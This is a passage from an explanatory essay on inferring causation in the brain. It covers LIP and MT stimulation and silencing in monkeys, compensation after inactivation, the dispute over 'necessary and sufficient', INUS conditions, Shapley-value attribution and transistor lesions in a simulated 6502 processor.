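where C is the strength of the motion and k is a constant. The monkey looks at the neurons' target if x reaches +B, and at the other target if it reaches −B. A current could either strengthen the evidence that arrives at each step or add a fixed amount to the total. For monkey B, the LIP results fitted best if the current moved x 16.9% of the way to the bound. Stimulating MT, the motion area that supplies the evidence, had the same effect as making 9.3% more of the dots drift together.

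If the dots have no net motion, a total that starts at s reaches +B first with probability (B + s)/2B. A head start of 0.169B would raise the share of looks at the neurons' target from 50% to 58%. It would also shorten decisions that would have ended the same way without it, which may be why the current affected timing more than choice.

Hanks and his co-authors concluded that LIP firing is causally related to forming a decision. Because they chose the stimulated trials at random, a common cause can't explain the result. But the current may not have acted only through LIP, because it also excites nerve fibres that connect LIP with other areas, and signals can travel along those fibres in both directions.

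### Silencing LIP and MT

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared MT and LIP in a similar task. Choice probability, which is 0.5 for a neuron whose firing doesn't predict the choice, averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP. LIP firing also rose and fell like a running total of the evidence. These recordings alone would suggest that LIP matters more.

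The researchers then injected muscimol into either MT or LIP and used an electrode array to confirm that the neurons were silent. In six MT sessions, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5%. It recovered when the researchers moved the dots to a part of the screen that the silenced neurons did not cover, so the drug had not simply made the animals drowsy. In 21 LIP sessions, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the monkeys showed no new preference for either side.

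The drug did have an effect in LIP. When the monkeys could look at either of two targets for a reward, silencing LIP in one hemisphere reduced looks towards the opposite side of space, which that hemisphere mainly deals with, by 8.9% on average. Katz and his co-authors concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear to be critical for judging motion. They suggested these signals might be feedback from a decision made elsewhere, or a by-product of long training.

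They also considered whether other areas had taken over. The lack of an effect was stable within and across sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side that the silenced hemisphere covers, to limit help from the other hemisphere, and the monkeys still did about as well as before.

They acknowledged that they had placed a target in the region of space that the silenced neurons covered, but never the dots. Zhou and Freedman (2019), in *Posterior Parietal Cortex Plays a Causal Role in Perceptual and Categorical Decisions*, tested the two arrangements separately. Monkeys looked at a green spot if dots moved one way and at a red spot if they moved the other, so the direction of motion did not determine which way the monkeys looked (University of Chicago, *Study examines role of posterior parietal cortex in recognizing and categorizing images*). Silencing LIP affected decisions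 in both arrangements, but impaired them more when the moving dots lay in the affected region than when a target did. Freedman took this to mean that LIP contributes more to making sense of an image than to planning the next action.

### A deficit that faded while the area stayed silent

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two time scales*, suspected that earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP and looked for effects too late. They found the relevant neurons along a strip of cortex 6 to 10 mm long, whereas Katz and colleagues had estimated that their drug spread through a sphere about 5 mm across. Jeurissen and colleagues therefore silenced roughly 1.5 times the volume of the earlier studies and tracked the monkeys' choices from the first trial.

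Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots. Two others saw one target flash on the left and another on the right, and reported which came first by looking at where it had been. Three of the monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the researchers used a virus to give LIP neurons an engineered receptor that silenced them when the animal received the drug clozapine. The researchers always silenced neurons in only one hemisphere.

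In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced area less often than they had just before. In pooled data from the sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were at first right on only about 60% of trials when the correct target was on the opposite side, compared with 80% to 100% when it was on the same side as the silenced area. The gap then shrank and had almost closed by trial 500. The change was statistically clear in three monkeys and borderline in the fourth.

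Recordings showed that LIP was still silent after the bias had gone. At the end of the session, two of the monkeys took a simpler test in which an experimenter held out a treat on each side. They strongly preferred the treat on the unaffected side, although they no longer neglected the affected side in the main task. The brain had compensated for the loss of LIP in the practised decision without correcting the animals' general neglect of the affected side.

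The initial bias also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol, though the drug silenced the neurons each time. The fourth monkey showed no such trend, but larger doses produced larger biases, and its doses varied between sessions, so the variation may have hidden a trend.

Averaging over a whole session can hide an effect that fades. Suppose that silencing an area lowers a monkey's accuracy on one side by 20 percentage points at first, and that this deficit shrinks steadily to zero by trial 500. Over a session of 1,500 trials, the average deficit is (10 × 500)/1,500, or about 3 points. Such fading can't fully explain the 2016 result, because Katz and his co-authors looked for changes within sessions and found none. Jeurissen and her co-authors suspect that unsilenced neurons at the edge of the smaller injections took over even faster. They also mention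 that the 2016 display contained conspicuous moving elements, which may have discouraged monkeys from adding up evidence over time.

The position of the dots doesn't explain the disagreement either. In the new motion task, the dots were always on the side that the silenced hemisphere does not cover, and the monkeys still showed a bias.

Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". Suddenly silencing LIP affected the monkeys' choices, but a few hundred trials later they could do the task without it. An experimenter who tested only at that later stage would find no deficit and might wrongly infer that LIP contributes nothing in an intact brain. Logically, several factors can each contribute to an outcome without being necessary for it, and this applies well beyond LIP.

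The 2016 result still supports two conclusions. Highly trained monkeys do not need the silenced part of LIP to judge motion well, and the late trials of the 2022 experiment confirm this for a larger part. Choice probability is also a poor guide to how much an area matters, since it was far higher in LIP than in MT, yet silencing LIP impaired the monkeys' judgments far less than silencing MT did. The result no longer supports the view that LIP's firing has no influence on these decisions.

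The 2022 experiment also does not show that LIP adds up the evidence. Its main effect was a bias, much like the effect of learning that one answer is more often correct. Silencing LIP in one hemisphere might tilt a competition between left and right even if the evidence is added up elsewhere. Jeurissen and her co-authors reply that one should expect a bias in either case, because LIP in the other hemisphere carries the evidence for both answers. This is a fair defence, but it means their experiment cannot show whether the evidence is added up in LIP or elsewhere.

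The importance of the parietal cortex may also change with practice. In mice that sorted sounds into categories, silencing it impaired decisions about new sounds but not well-learned ones, according to Fudan University's *Causal contribution of posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision making* (2025). It also impaired decisions about familiar sounds when the categories changed. If LIP is similar, testing monkeys on a well-practised task would underestimate its role during learning.

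### Compensation within a third of a second

MT is the clearest example of an area these decisions depend on, but monkeys can compensate for small losses there too. On a random half of trials, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction (*Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*). When the light cut firing by more than about 45%, the monkeys chose that direction less often, as if about 2% fewer of the dots had been drifting that way.

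The bias faded over tens of minutes, as in LIP. It also depended on trial length, and the monkeys behaved almost normally when the dots and the light stayed on for more than 350 milliseconds. Fetsch and his co-authors suggest that the areas that receive signals from MT changed how they used those signals. More usable signals presumably remain when only a small cluster is quiet than when muscimol has silenced every nearby cell, which would explain why the MT deficit in the 2016 experiment was so much larger.

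### A stronger correlation and no deficit

The ventral intraparietal area (VIP) and the dorsal medial superior temporal area (MSTd), which both respond when a monkey moves or seems to move, show the same mismatch between correlation and the effect of silencing. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* (Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues, 2018) re-analysed experiments in which monkeys sat on a moving platform or watched a moving pattern and judged whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead. Neurons in VIP predicted the monkeys' answers considerably better than neurons in MSTd, although neurons in the two areas were about equally sensitive to heading. But silencing MSTd impaired the judgements substantially, while silencing VIP did not.

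The recordings and the silencing in VIP had come from different monkeys, so the mismatch might have reflected differences between animals. The researchers therefore silenced places in another monkey's VIP where they had already found neurons that predicted its choices well, and the result was similar.

It is tempting to conclude that VIP plays no part in judging heading. Lakshminarasimhan and his co-authors show that this does not follow, and a simplified version of their argument needs only a little arithmetic. Suppose the brain forms its estimate of heading by combining one estimate from each area:

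estimate = a × (VIP estimate) + (1 − a) × (MSTd estimate).

If the errors in the two areas are independent, with variances V and M, the variance of the combined estimate is

a²V + (1 − a)²M.

If V = 3, M = 1 and a = 0.5, the combined variance is 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1. If VIP is silenced and the brain relies wholly on MSTd, rather than treating the silence as evidence, the variance is M, which is also 1, so the monkey performs as well as before. Silencing MSTd instead leaves a variance of 3, and the smallest turn the monkey can reliably detect becomes √3 times as large, an increase of 73%.

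In the intact brain, the VIP estimate correlates with the final judgement at 0.87 and the MSTd estimate at 0.50. These invented numbers reproduce the whole pattern, in which VIP correlates more strongly with the judgement but silencing it does no harm. VIP still supplies half of every judgement, and silencing it is harmless only because the brain was giving it too much weight. The best value of a would have been 0.25, which would have given a variance of 0.75.

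The real data also fit the opposite account, in which the brain gives VIP too little weight and VIP activity predicts the answers largely because it shares noise with MSTd. Which account is right depends on how noise in the two areas is correlated, which is very hard to measure. The researchers propose measuring how well neurons predict choices while one of the areas is silenced, because the predictions for that experiment differ between the two accounts. *A Causal Role of Area hMST for Self-Motion Perception in Humans* describes VIP's role as not fully resolved, citing one earlier study in favour of a causal role and a later one against it.

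### Recording while the neurons are silent

Electrodes can still record from a silenced area because they also pick up local field potentials, voltage changes that are slower than spikes and partly reflect signals arriving from elsewhere. In *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026) used this to separate signals that might affect a decision from signals that could not do so through the silenced neurons. They recorded from MT in two monkeys that judged motion and from V4, a visual area that responds to form, in two that judged shapes. In each of 14 sessions they recorded before and after injecting muscimol. The drug stopped the local neurons from firing and made the monkeys worse at both tasks, so they compared trials of different difficulty on which the animals had done equally well.

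| Frequency band | Choice probability before | Choice probability after |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma, 70–150 Hz | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma, 30–70 Hz | 0.526 | 0.521 |

The low-gamma signal still predicted the choice when the neurons around the electrode could no longer influence anything, so it must have reflected something from outside the area, such as feedback from a decision or an input that also went to other areas. At still lower frequencies, part of the link with the choice came from the outcome of earlier trials, a common cause like the invented monkey's leaning.

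The monkeys' worse performance is better evidence that MT and V4 contribute to the decision than the loss of the high-gamma signal, which the researchers also interpret as consistent with a causal contribution. High-gamma activity closely follows local firing, so muscimol would have abolished it even if the firing had only reflected a decision made elsewhere. All the choice probabilities are also very close to 0.5, so the method distinguishes between weak signals.

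### Most of the mouse cortex can go silent

Meshulam and her co-authors found activity related to the coming movement almost everywhere in the mouse brain, but experiments that silence one small area at a time suggest that far fewer areas matter for the choice. In *Sensory coding and the causal impact of mouse cortex in a visual decision* (2021), Zatka-Haas, Steinmetz and colleagues trained mice to compare the contrast of two images and answer by turning a wheel. They found movement-related activity across the whole upper surface of the cortex. Silencing parts of that surface with light changed the mice's choices only when the light fell on the visual cortex or on a frontal area called MOs. These were also the areas that carried information about the images.

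Similar maps from other tasks gave consistent results. *Mouse frontal cortex mediates additive multisensory decisions* reports silencing 52 places while mice made decisions based on sights and sounds. Silencing had effects in visual areas, frontal areas and a region at the side that probably includes auditory cortex. *Open source laser-scanning photostimulation for neuroscience with Zapit* describes a test in which four mice licked towards the side where their whiskers had received the stronger stimulus. The experimenters silenced 17 pairs of places. Silencing during the stimulus had an effect at only two pairs, one in the area that receives signals from the whiskers and the other in a frontal motor area.

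These maps are good evidence that most movement-related activity in the cortex is not needed for the choice. But they cover only the surface, because the light doesn't reach deep structures. The experiments also silence only one place, or one matching pair, at a time, so they would miss an area if another area can take over its role.

Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, studied rats that listened to sounds and chose a side according to the evidence they had accumulated. Silencing the parietal cortex in one hemisphere produced no preference for either side, and silencing it in both reduced accuracy by only 3.6%. But when the researchers had also silenced a frontal area, the frontal orienting fields, silencing the parietal cortex on one side produced a strong bias, as it did when the rats could choose freely. The researchers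 suggest that the parietal cortex sends a weak signal about which side to choose, and that a stronger signal from the frontal area normally overrides it.

### When silencing removes too much

An experimenter can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that an area is responsible for a skill because silencing it destroys that skill. Timothy Otchy and his colleagues showed this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), using rats that had learned to press a lever in a precisely timed pattern and zebra finches, which learn their courtship songs.

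Temporarily silencing the rats' motor cortex severely disrupted the pattern of movements. Yet rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed could still perform it after a period of recovery. Similarly, silencing a small area called Nif badly degraded the finches' song, but after permanent damage to Nif the song recovered on its own within days.

If temporarily silencing a brain area and permanently damaging it both removed only what the area contributes, silencing should not do more lasting harm to a skill than damage does. The researchers traced the finches' results to HVC, an area that helps to control song and receives signals from Nif. Suddenly silencing Nif disturbed HVC activity. After permanent damage to Nif, HVC activity returned to normal over the same days in which the song recovered. This fits homeostatic regulation, in which neurons adjust their own excitability until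 they are about as active as usual.

A calculation shows how a circuit can fail and recover in this way. Suppose a neuron in the second area fires whenever its total input exceeds 8. It receives a steady input of 5 from the first area and a patterned input from elsewhere that alternates between 2 and 6. The total alternates between 7 and 11, so the neuron fires in time with the pattern. If an experimenter silences the first area, the total alternates between 2 and 6 and the neuron never fires. Over the next few days, the neuron becomes more excitable and its threshold falls to 4. It then fires in time with the pattern again, although the first area is still silent and never supplied any of the pattern.

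The first area in this example has a permissive role. Other circuits need its activity to work, but the details of that activity do not determine what those circuits do. An area with an instructive role partly determines what they do, so a different pattern of firing would lead to a different movement, song or choice. A film projector needs both electricity and a film, and without either one there is no picture, but only the film determines what the picture shows.

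Recovery after damage may not prove that an area's role was permissive. The brain may have lost an instructive signal and learned to manage without it, as monkeys seem to do when LIP is silent. The rat results alone leave this possibility open. The finches provide stronger evidence for a permissive role because the researchers recorded the disturbance in HVC and saw it disappear as the song returned.

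The results from LIP and Nif together show why it is hard to choose when to test for a deficit. An immediate test measures behavior before other areas have compensated for the loss, but also before they have recovered from suddenly losing a steady input. Waiting gives those areas time to recover, but also time to compensate, which can mask the deficit. Faster silencing methods, such as those using light, do not remove this difficulty because they make the loss more abrupt.

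The specific impairment can help show whether silencing an area caused a general disturbance of later areas. When Katz and his co-authors silenced part of MT, the monkeys became worse at judging motion in one part of the visual field but not in another. A general disturbance would be unlikely to affect only one part. Otchy and his co-authors used a more direct check, recording from connected areas during silencing, but this requires knowing which areas to record from.

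### Adding activity instead of removing it

Stimulation provides better evidence of an instructive role when different patterns of added activity have different, predictable effects. In MT, neurons that prefer the same direction of motion lie together in columns, so an experimenter can stimulate neurons that prefer a chosen direction. In *Cortical microstimulation influences perceptual judgements of motion direction* (1990), Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome found that a weak current made monkeys report the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often. A current that merely disturbed the animals would have made them less accurate without favouring that direction.

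Later experiments found further similarities between the effects of stimulation and real motion. In *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003) found that stimulating MT neurons made decisions for the neurons' preferred direction faster and decisions for the opposite direction slower. They concluded that the brain treats the activity of these neurons as evidence for one direction and against the other. In another version of the task, monkeys could decline to answer and take a small, certain reward. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of work on the visual cortex, reports that stimulation changed how often they chose this option in much the same way as a change in the motion on the screen plus a little extra noise.

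Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy, who can describe what they experience during stimulation. In 2012 Josef Parvizi and his colleagues stimulated face-selective sites in the fusiform gyrus of one such patient. He reported that the face of the doctor in front of him was changing into someone else's, and he noticed nothing comparable when the researchers only pretended to turn on the current. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and his colleagues stimulated similar sites in another patient, who saw parts of faces on objects such as a box and a ball.

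These reports are much more specific than reports of a flash of light or a general blur. The second is especially informative because a current that only disrupted face processing would probably not add a face to a box. Together with recordings showing that the same sites respond to faces, these reports are good evidence that activity there can influence whether and how a person sees a face.

If stimulating a brain area produces an effect, that does not show that the area normally produces it. Pressing gently on a closed eye can make a person see patches of light, although people do not ordinarily see by means of pressure. Similarly, an electric current makes many neurons fire together in a rhythm chosen by the experimenter, a pattern the brain might never generate by itself. If the person then sees a face or makes a choice, the experiment shows that such activity can have that result under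 those conditions, but not whether the area's ordinary activity does.

The current can also travel backwards along a fibre and activate the area the fibre comes from, and a burst of stimulation can silence nearby neurons for a time. Fetsch and colleagues add that electrical interference makes it hard to record what the neurons are doing during stimulation. An experimenter who believes she has activated an area may therefore have partly inactivated it, or activated another area several centimetres away.

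The evidence from MT is convincing because methods with different weaknesses agree. MT neurons respond to the direction of real motion, silencing them impairs judgements in the matching part of the visual field, and stimulating them shifts judgements in the direction that their normal responses predict. An off-target effect might imitate one of these results but is unlikely to imitate all of them. The human face experiments include recording and stimulation but not silencing, and they involve a small number of patients whose surgeons chose the sites for medical reasons. They do not establish whether the experience of a face arises in the stimulated area or in other areas that receive its signals.

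## What do "necessary" and "sufficient" mean when many factors act together?

Neuroscientists often call a group of neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour if silencing the neurons abolishes the behaviour and activating them produces it. Sullivan (2016), in *Optogenetics, Pluralism and Progress*, quotes the neuroscientist Michael Häusser's claim that researchers who control neurons with light can "prove both necessity (by inactivating neuronal populations) and sufficiency (by activating the same neurons)". The phrase "necessary and sufficient" appears in about 3,500 papers a year in genetics, cell biology and neuroscience, according to Nature's *The phrase ‘necessary and sufficient’ blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018). It fits badly with cases like the brain area LIP, which influenced monkeys' choices even though the monkeys soon managed without it.

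### The dispute over the phrase

In logic, the two words allow no exceptions. Having four equal sides and four equal angles is both necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because every square has them and no other polygon does. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *'Necessary and sufficient' in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that experiments in biology do not establish this relation. A fruit fly needs the gene *eyeless* to grow a retina. Geneticists often call the gene sufficient as well, because eye tissue grows in a leg or a wing when they switch it on there. But many other genes are also needed, and most cells that contain *eyeless* never become part of an eye.

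Activating one gene or one set of neurons may trigger a process, but, as the Yoshiharas write, it is "not actually sufficient for executing the whole effect itself" (quoted in Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons*, 2018). They recommend replacing "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", though they would prefer researchers to drop such phrases and state the limits of each experiment.

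The Yoshiharas also think the phrase "necessary and sufficient" has held back research. Biologists define a command neuron as one that is necessary and sufficient to start a behaviour. The Mauthner cell, a large neuron that sets off a fast escape in fish and amphibians, does not qualify, since goldfish that have lost it can still make fast starts through other pathways. By the Yoshiharas' count, only three command neurons meet the strict criteria, one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. With so few examples, biologists began to doubt that command neurons exist, even though the Mauthner cell does trigger escapes.

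Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments. "Necessary" means that removing a gene's function stopped a process. "Sufficient" means that adding the function caused the process to occur in excess, or at an abnormal time or place. Geneticists who call a gene sufficient don't mean that it would work by itself. In this usage, a gene with a backup may be sufficient without being necessary, and a gene that works only in combination with others may be necessary without being sufficient. Anderson and Sternberg think that switching to "indispensable and inducing" would only replace one shorthand with another.

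Anderson and Sternberg accept that the phrase "necessary and sufficient" is more ambiguous in neuroscience than in genetics. A geneticist removes and adds the same gene, but when an experimenter silences and then activates a population of neurons, different cells may account for the two results. This may be true even of the fruit fly's command neurons. In *A single pair of interneurons commands the Drosophila feeding motor program*, Flood, Iguchi, Yoshihara and colleagues (2013) traced feeding to two cells. Anderson and Sternberg note that activating one of the two might be enough to start feeding, while preventing it might require inhibiting both. They would therefore call the cells necessary and sufficient "as a population".

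Anderson and Sternberg are probably right about what specialists mean, and a definition that includes "in the stated circumstances" avoids most of the Yoshiharas' objection. But Anderson and Sternberg admit that stating the circumstances is too cumbersome for an abstract. Readers who see only the abstract may mistake a result from one experimental set-up for a fact about how the brain normally produces the behaviour.

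In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin (2016) raises an objection that better wording would not resolve. When researchers call a circuit sufficient for a cat to chase a mouse, he argues, they mean that activating the circuit was all *they* had to do. The rest of the cat did everything else, and they may know very little about how. He concludes that "to intervene is not to explain". This is a good reason not to treat the experiment as an explanation of chasing, but the circuit may still be one of its causes, and finding causes is useful. Anderson and Sternberg give the example of biologists who spent years studying genes and proteins that rose and fell with the body's daily clock but were only readouts of it. The work became more productive after Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer discovered the *per* genes, central to the clock.

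Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist, argues in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems* that a behaviour depends on many circumstances that are sufficient only together, and that researchers almost never know all of them. For example, unmeasured levels of neuromodulators, chemicals that can drastically change how a circuit works, may differ between two experiments, so a region may seem sufficient in one and not in the other. Lindsay recommends modelling the whole process that leads to a behaviour, and using silencing and stimulation to improve the models.

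*Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* shows why such models need testing. The researchers built model networks to reproduce two reference circuits whose wiring they knew, then simulated silencing one area. In the first circuit, the silenced area sent no signals back to the area that determined success, so silencing it should not have changed the success rate. In the second, silencing it lowered the rate by about 3 percentage points. One type of model wrongly predicted that every trial would succeed. Models with more biological detail came closer.

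### A behaviour that depends on three areas

Suppose that a behaviour occurs whenever area Z is active together with at least one of areas X and Y:

behaviour = Z and (X or Y).

X and Y might be two pathways that can each start a fish's escape, and Z might be the motor neurons that both use. All three are active in the intact animal.

| Silent areas | Areas still active | Does the behaviour occur? |
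|---|---|---|
| None | X, Y, Z | Yes |
| X | Y, Z | Yes |
| Y | X, Z | Yes |
| Z | X, Y | No |
| X and Y | Z | No |
| X and Z | Y | No |
| Y and Z | X | No |

An experimenter who silences one area at a time will conclude that only Z matters. If she silences X and then also silences Y in the same animal, the behaviour will stop when Y goes silent, and she may wrongly attribute the behaviour to Y alone. The rats in the previous section are a real example, since silencing their parietal cortex on one side produced a bias only when a frontal area was also silent.

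Stimulation gives different results. When X and Y are both quiet, stimulating X produces the behaviour if Z is active and does nothing if Z is silent. In the geneticists' shorthand, X is sufficient but not necessary, Z is necessary but not sufficient, and no area is both. Yet an experimenter who treated X and Y as a single population would find that population both necessary and sufficient, as long as Z was active. Anderson and Sternberg suspected this pattern in the fly's two feeding neurons.

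The dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, may resemble X. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that several studies found it unnecessary for retrieving memories, although activating it can be sufficient to retrieve one. The article argues that the negative findings show only that the dentate gyrus is dispensable under the conditions tested.

In 1965 the philosopher J. L. Mackie introduced the term "INUS condition" for causes like X, which are insufficient but necessary parts of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. X is insufficient by itself. X and Z together are sufficient, and X is a necessary part of that pair because Z alone would not produce the behaviour. The pair is unnecessary because Y and Z together would also produce it. Z is necessary because it is part of every sufficient combination.

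An INUS condition can make a large difference to how often a behaviour occurs. If each of the three areas is active on a random half of trials, independently of the others, then

P(behaviour | do(X on)) = P(Z on) = 0.50,

P(behaviour | do(X off)) = P(Y and Z on) = 0.25.

The behaviour is twice as likely with X forced on as with X forced off, but silencing X has no effect when all three areas are active.

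Nachev, Rees and Frackowiak (2019), in *Lost in translation*, think that most causes in the brain are INUS conditions and that the sufficient combinations are very large. They compare the brain to a large artificial network, whose performance often declines gradually as researchers switch off more units, with no single unit being critical. Suppose, as a simple example, that a behaviour occurs whenever at least 60 of 100 neurons are active. Silencing any 40 changes nothing, but then silencing any other neuron abolishes the behaviour. Every neuron is an INUS condition, but testing them one at a time would suggest that none matters.

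The sufficient combinations can also differ between animals. Nachev and his co-authors cite Eve Marder's research on a circuit of about 30 neurons that drives movements of the lobster's gut. Different neuronal settings can produce the same rhythm, both in different lobsters and in one lobster at different times. Averaging results over many animals could therefore describe a circuit that none of them has.

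In the X, Y, Z example, Y may be active all along (redundancy), or it may become active only once X is silenced (compensation). Compensation can also happen within a single run of a language model. Both would produce the same table of results, so an experimenter would have to record from Y while silencing X to tell them apart.

### Dividing the credit

In the 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the proceeds of a joint enterprise among its members. Applied to a brain, his method starts with every part switched off and switches the parts on one at a time. Each part gets credit for the change that occurs when it is switched on. That credit depends on the order, so a part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

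| Order of switching on | Area that starts the behaviour |
|---|---|
| X, Y, Z | Z |
| Y, X, Z | Z |
| X, Z, Y | Z |
| Y, Z, X | Z |
| Z, X, Y | X |
| Z, Y, X | Y |

Z starts the behaviour in four of the six orders, and X and Y each start it in one. The Shapley values are therefore 2/3 for Z and 1/6 each for X and Y.

With many parts, listing every order is impractical, but the general formula, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) gives it, groups together the orders in which the same parts come first. Let v(S) be the outcome when only the parts in set S are active, with v = 0 when none is. For part i in a system of n parts,

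φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other parts and |S| is the number of parts in the set. X makes a difference only when S contains Z and not Y, which gives 1! × 1!/3! = 1/6. Z makes a difference when S is X alone, Y alone, or both, which gives 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3.

The argument for this average is that it is the only one that meets four conditions. The values add up to the total outcome, interchangeable parts get equal values, a part that never makes a difference gets zero, and when two outcomes are added together, each part's value is the sum of its values for the two outcomes. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, illustrate the idea with people who want to split a shared office's energy bill fairly. Fairness is a sensible requirement for a bill, but it is less clear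 that a physiologist needs it, since neurons are not owed a fair share.

A Shapley value is an average, so it can hide how the parts work together. Consider a second system in which the strength of a behaviour is

2/3 × Z + 1/6 × X + 1/6 × Y,

where each letter is 1 if the area is active and 0 if it is silent. The Shapley values are the same as before. But here silencing X always weakens the behaviour by a sixth, while in the first system it abolishes the behaviour if Y is silent and otherwise has no effect.

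Fakhar and Hilgetag describe a measure that separates such cases. It takes the Shapley value of two parts treated as one unit, then subtracts the value that each has while the other is silent. In the first system, X and Y as a unit have a value of 1/2, because the behaviour then needs both that unit and Z. X also has a value of 1/2 when Y is silent, as does Y when X is silent. The interaction is therefore 1/2 − 1/2 − 1/2 = −1/2, and the minus sign means that X and Y are redundant. For X and Z the interaction is 1 − 0 − 1/2 = +1/2, so they achieve more together than separately. In the second system the interaction is zero for every pair.

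Researchers can also report a part's effect in every context instead of averaging the effects. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) describes the Shapley value as the mean of these effects. X has an effect of 1 when only Z is active and 0 in the other three contexts. For three parts, this list is short enough to print, and it gives a reader more information than X's Shapley value of 1/6.

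Shapley values also depend on how researchers define the outcome. If X and Y each supply half the force of an escape, and researchers count only escapes at full force, all three areas become necessary and each gets 1/3. This choice matters in real experiments too. The rats that could still press a lever in a timed pattern after losing their motor cortex had learned the pattern before the loss. Sullivan describes an earlier experiment by the same laboratory in which rats that lost their motor cortex before training could not learn the pattern at all. The motor cortex is therefore necessary for learning this skill but not for performing it later, and a single score for its importance would hide that difference.

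The values also depend on how the experimenter divides the brain into parts. X and Y have a combined value of 1/3 when counted separately but 1/2 when counted as one population, even though the brain is the same in both cases.

### Silencing several parts at once

In 2004 Eytan Ruppin's group, working with Claus Hilgetag, proposed using Shapley values to analyse experiments that silence several parts of a nervous system in different combinations. They tried it on a model circuit and on data from experiments that temporarily silenced brain areas in animals.

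Fakhar and Hilgetag later applied it to an artificial network of 19 neurons that played the arcade game Space Invaders. An evolutionary algorithm had designed the network's wiring. The network scored only 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person, but it was small enough to study thoroughly. The researchers removed its neurons and connections one at a time, then in many combinations.

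Removing neurons one at a time suggested that two of the input neurons were critical and that neuron 0 hardly mattered. But when the researchers removed single connections, losing neuron 0's connection to itself did the most damage, even though removing neuron 0 with all 11 of its connections did no harm. The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first and gave a negative value to an input neuron that single removals had not picked out.

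Neuron 0 stood for "do nothing". The input neuron drove it, and its connection to itself inhibited it. When the researchers removed the self-connection, neuron 0 became so active that the player froze. When they also removed the connection from the input neuron, nothing drove neuron 0 and the player recovered. Physiologists call such a recovery the Sprague effect, after experiments in cats in which a second lesion partly reversed the harm from the first.

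A two-part example shows where the negative value comes from. Let D be the drive to neuron 0 and L the loop that restrains it, and suppose the network plays well (score 1) unless D is present without L (score 0). Adding L raises the score by 1 if D is already present and has no effect otherwise, so L's average over the two orders is +1/2. Adding D lowers the score by 1 if L is absent and has no effect otherwise, so D's average is −1/2. Removing D alone from the full system changes nothing, which is why single removals did not reveal its effect.

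Fakhar and Hilgetag call the results of single removals biased. That criticism is fair if the results are used to rank how much each part contributes, but too harsh if the question is what would happen if one neuron failed, which a single removal answers correctly. The removals that hurt the score most also did most to disturb the correlations between neurons. This agreement is not independent support, because both measures came from removing one part at a time and so missed any effect that appears only when several parts are removed together. The Shapley values did not explain the freezing either. They helped the researchers decide where to look, but the explanation came from examining what the neurons were doing.

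In a follow-up, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) extended the method to contributions that change over time. A unit's activity can be a poor guide to its contribution, because the contribution also depends on how later parts of the network transform that activity.

This method would be much harder to use on a living brain. With 20 areas, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations to silence. Researchers can estimate the values from a sample, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did with 1,000 orders, but even a sample would require far more silencing than most animal experiments attempt. A monkey's brain can also compensate within a session, whereas their network could not adapt during the tests. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* nevertheless recommends manipulating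 several areas at once in monkeys, because it is risky to infer necessity or sufficiency from a single area.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understand completely. They used an accurate simulation of the MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor processor from early home computers, and treated three video games as its behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

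| Effect of removing one transistor | Number of transistors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No game affected | 1,565 | 45% |
| All three games fail | 1,560 | 44% |
| One or two games fail | 385 | 11% |

Some of the transistors in the last row were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist who found neurons like these might conclude that they were Donkey Kong cells. Jonas and Kording call such a conclusion "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game needs and another doesn't. Removing each transistor in turn identified every transistor that each game needed, but did not reveal how the processor works.

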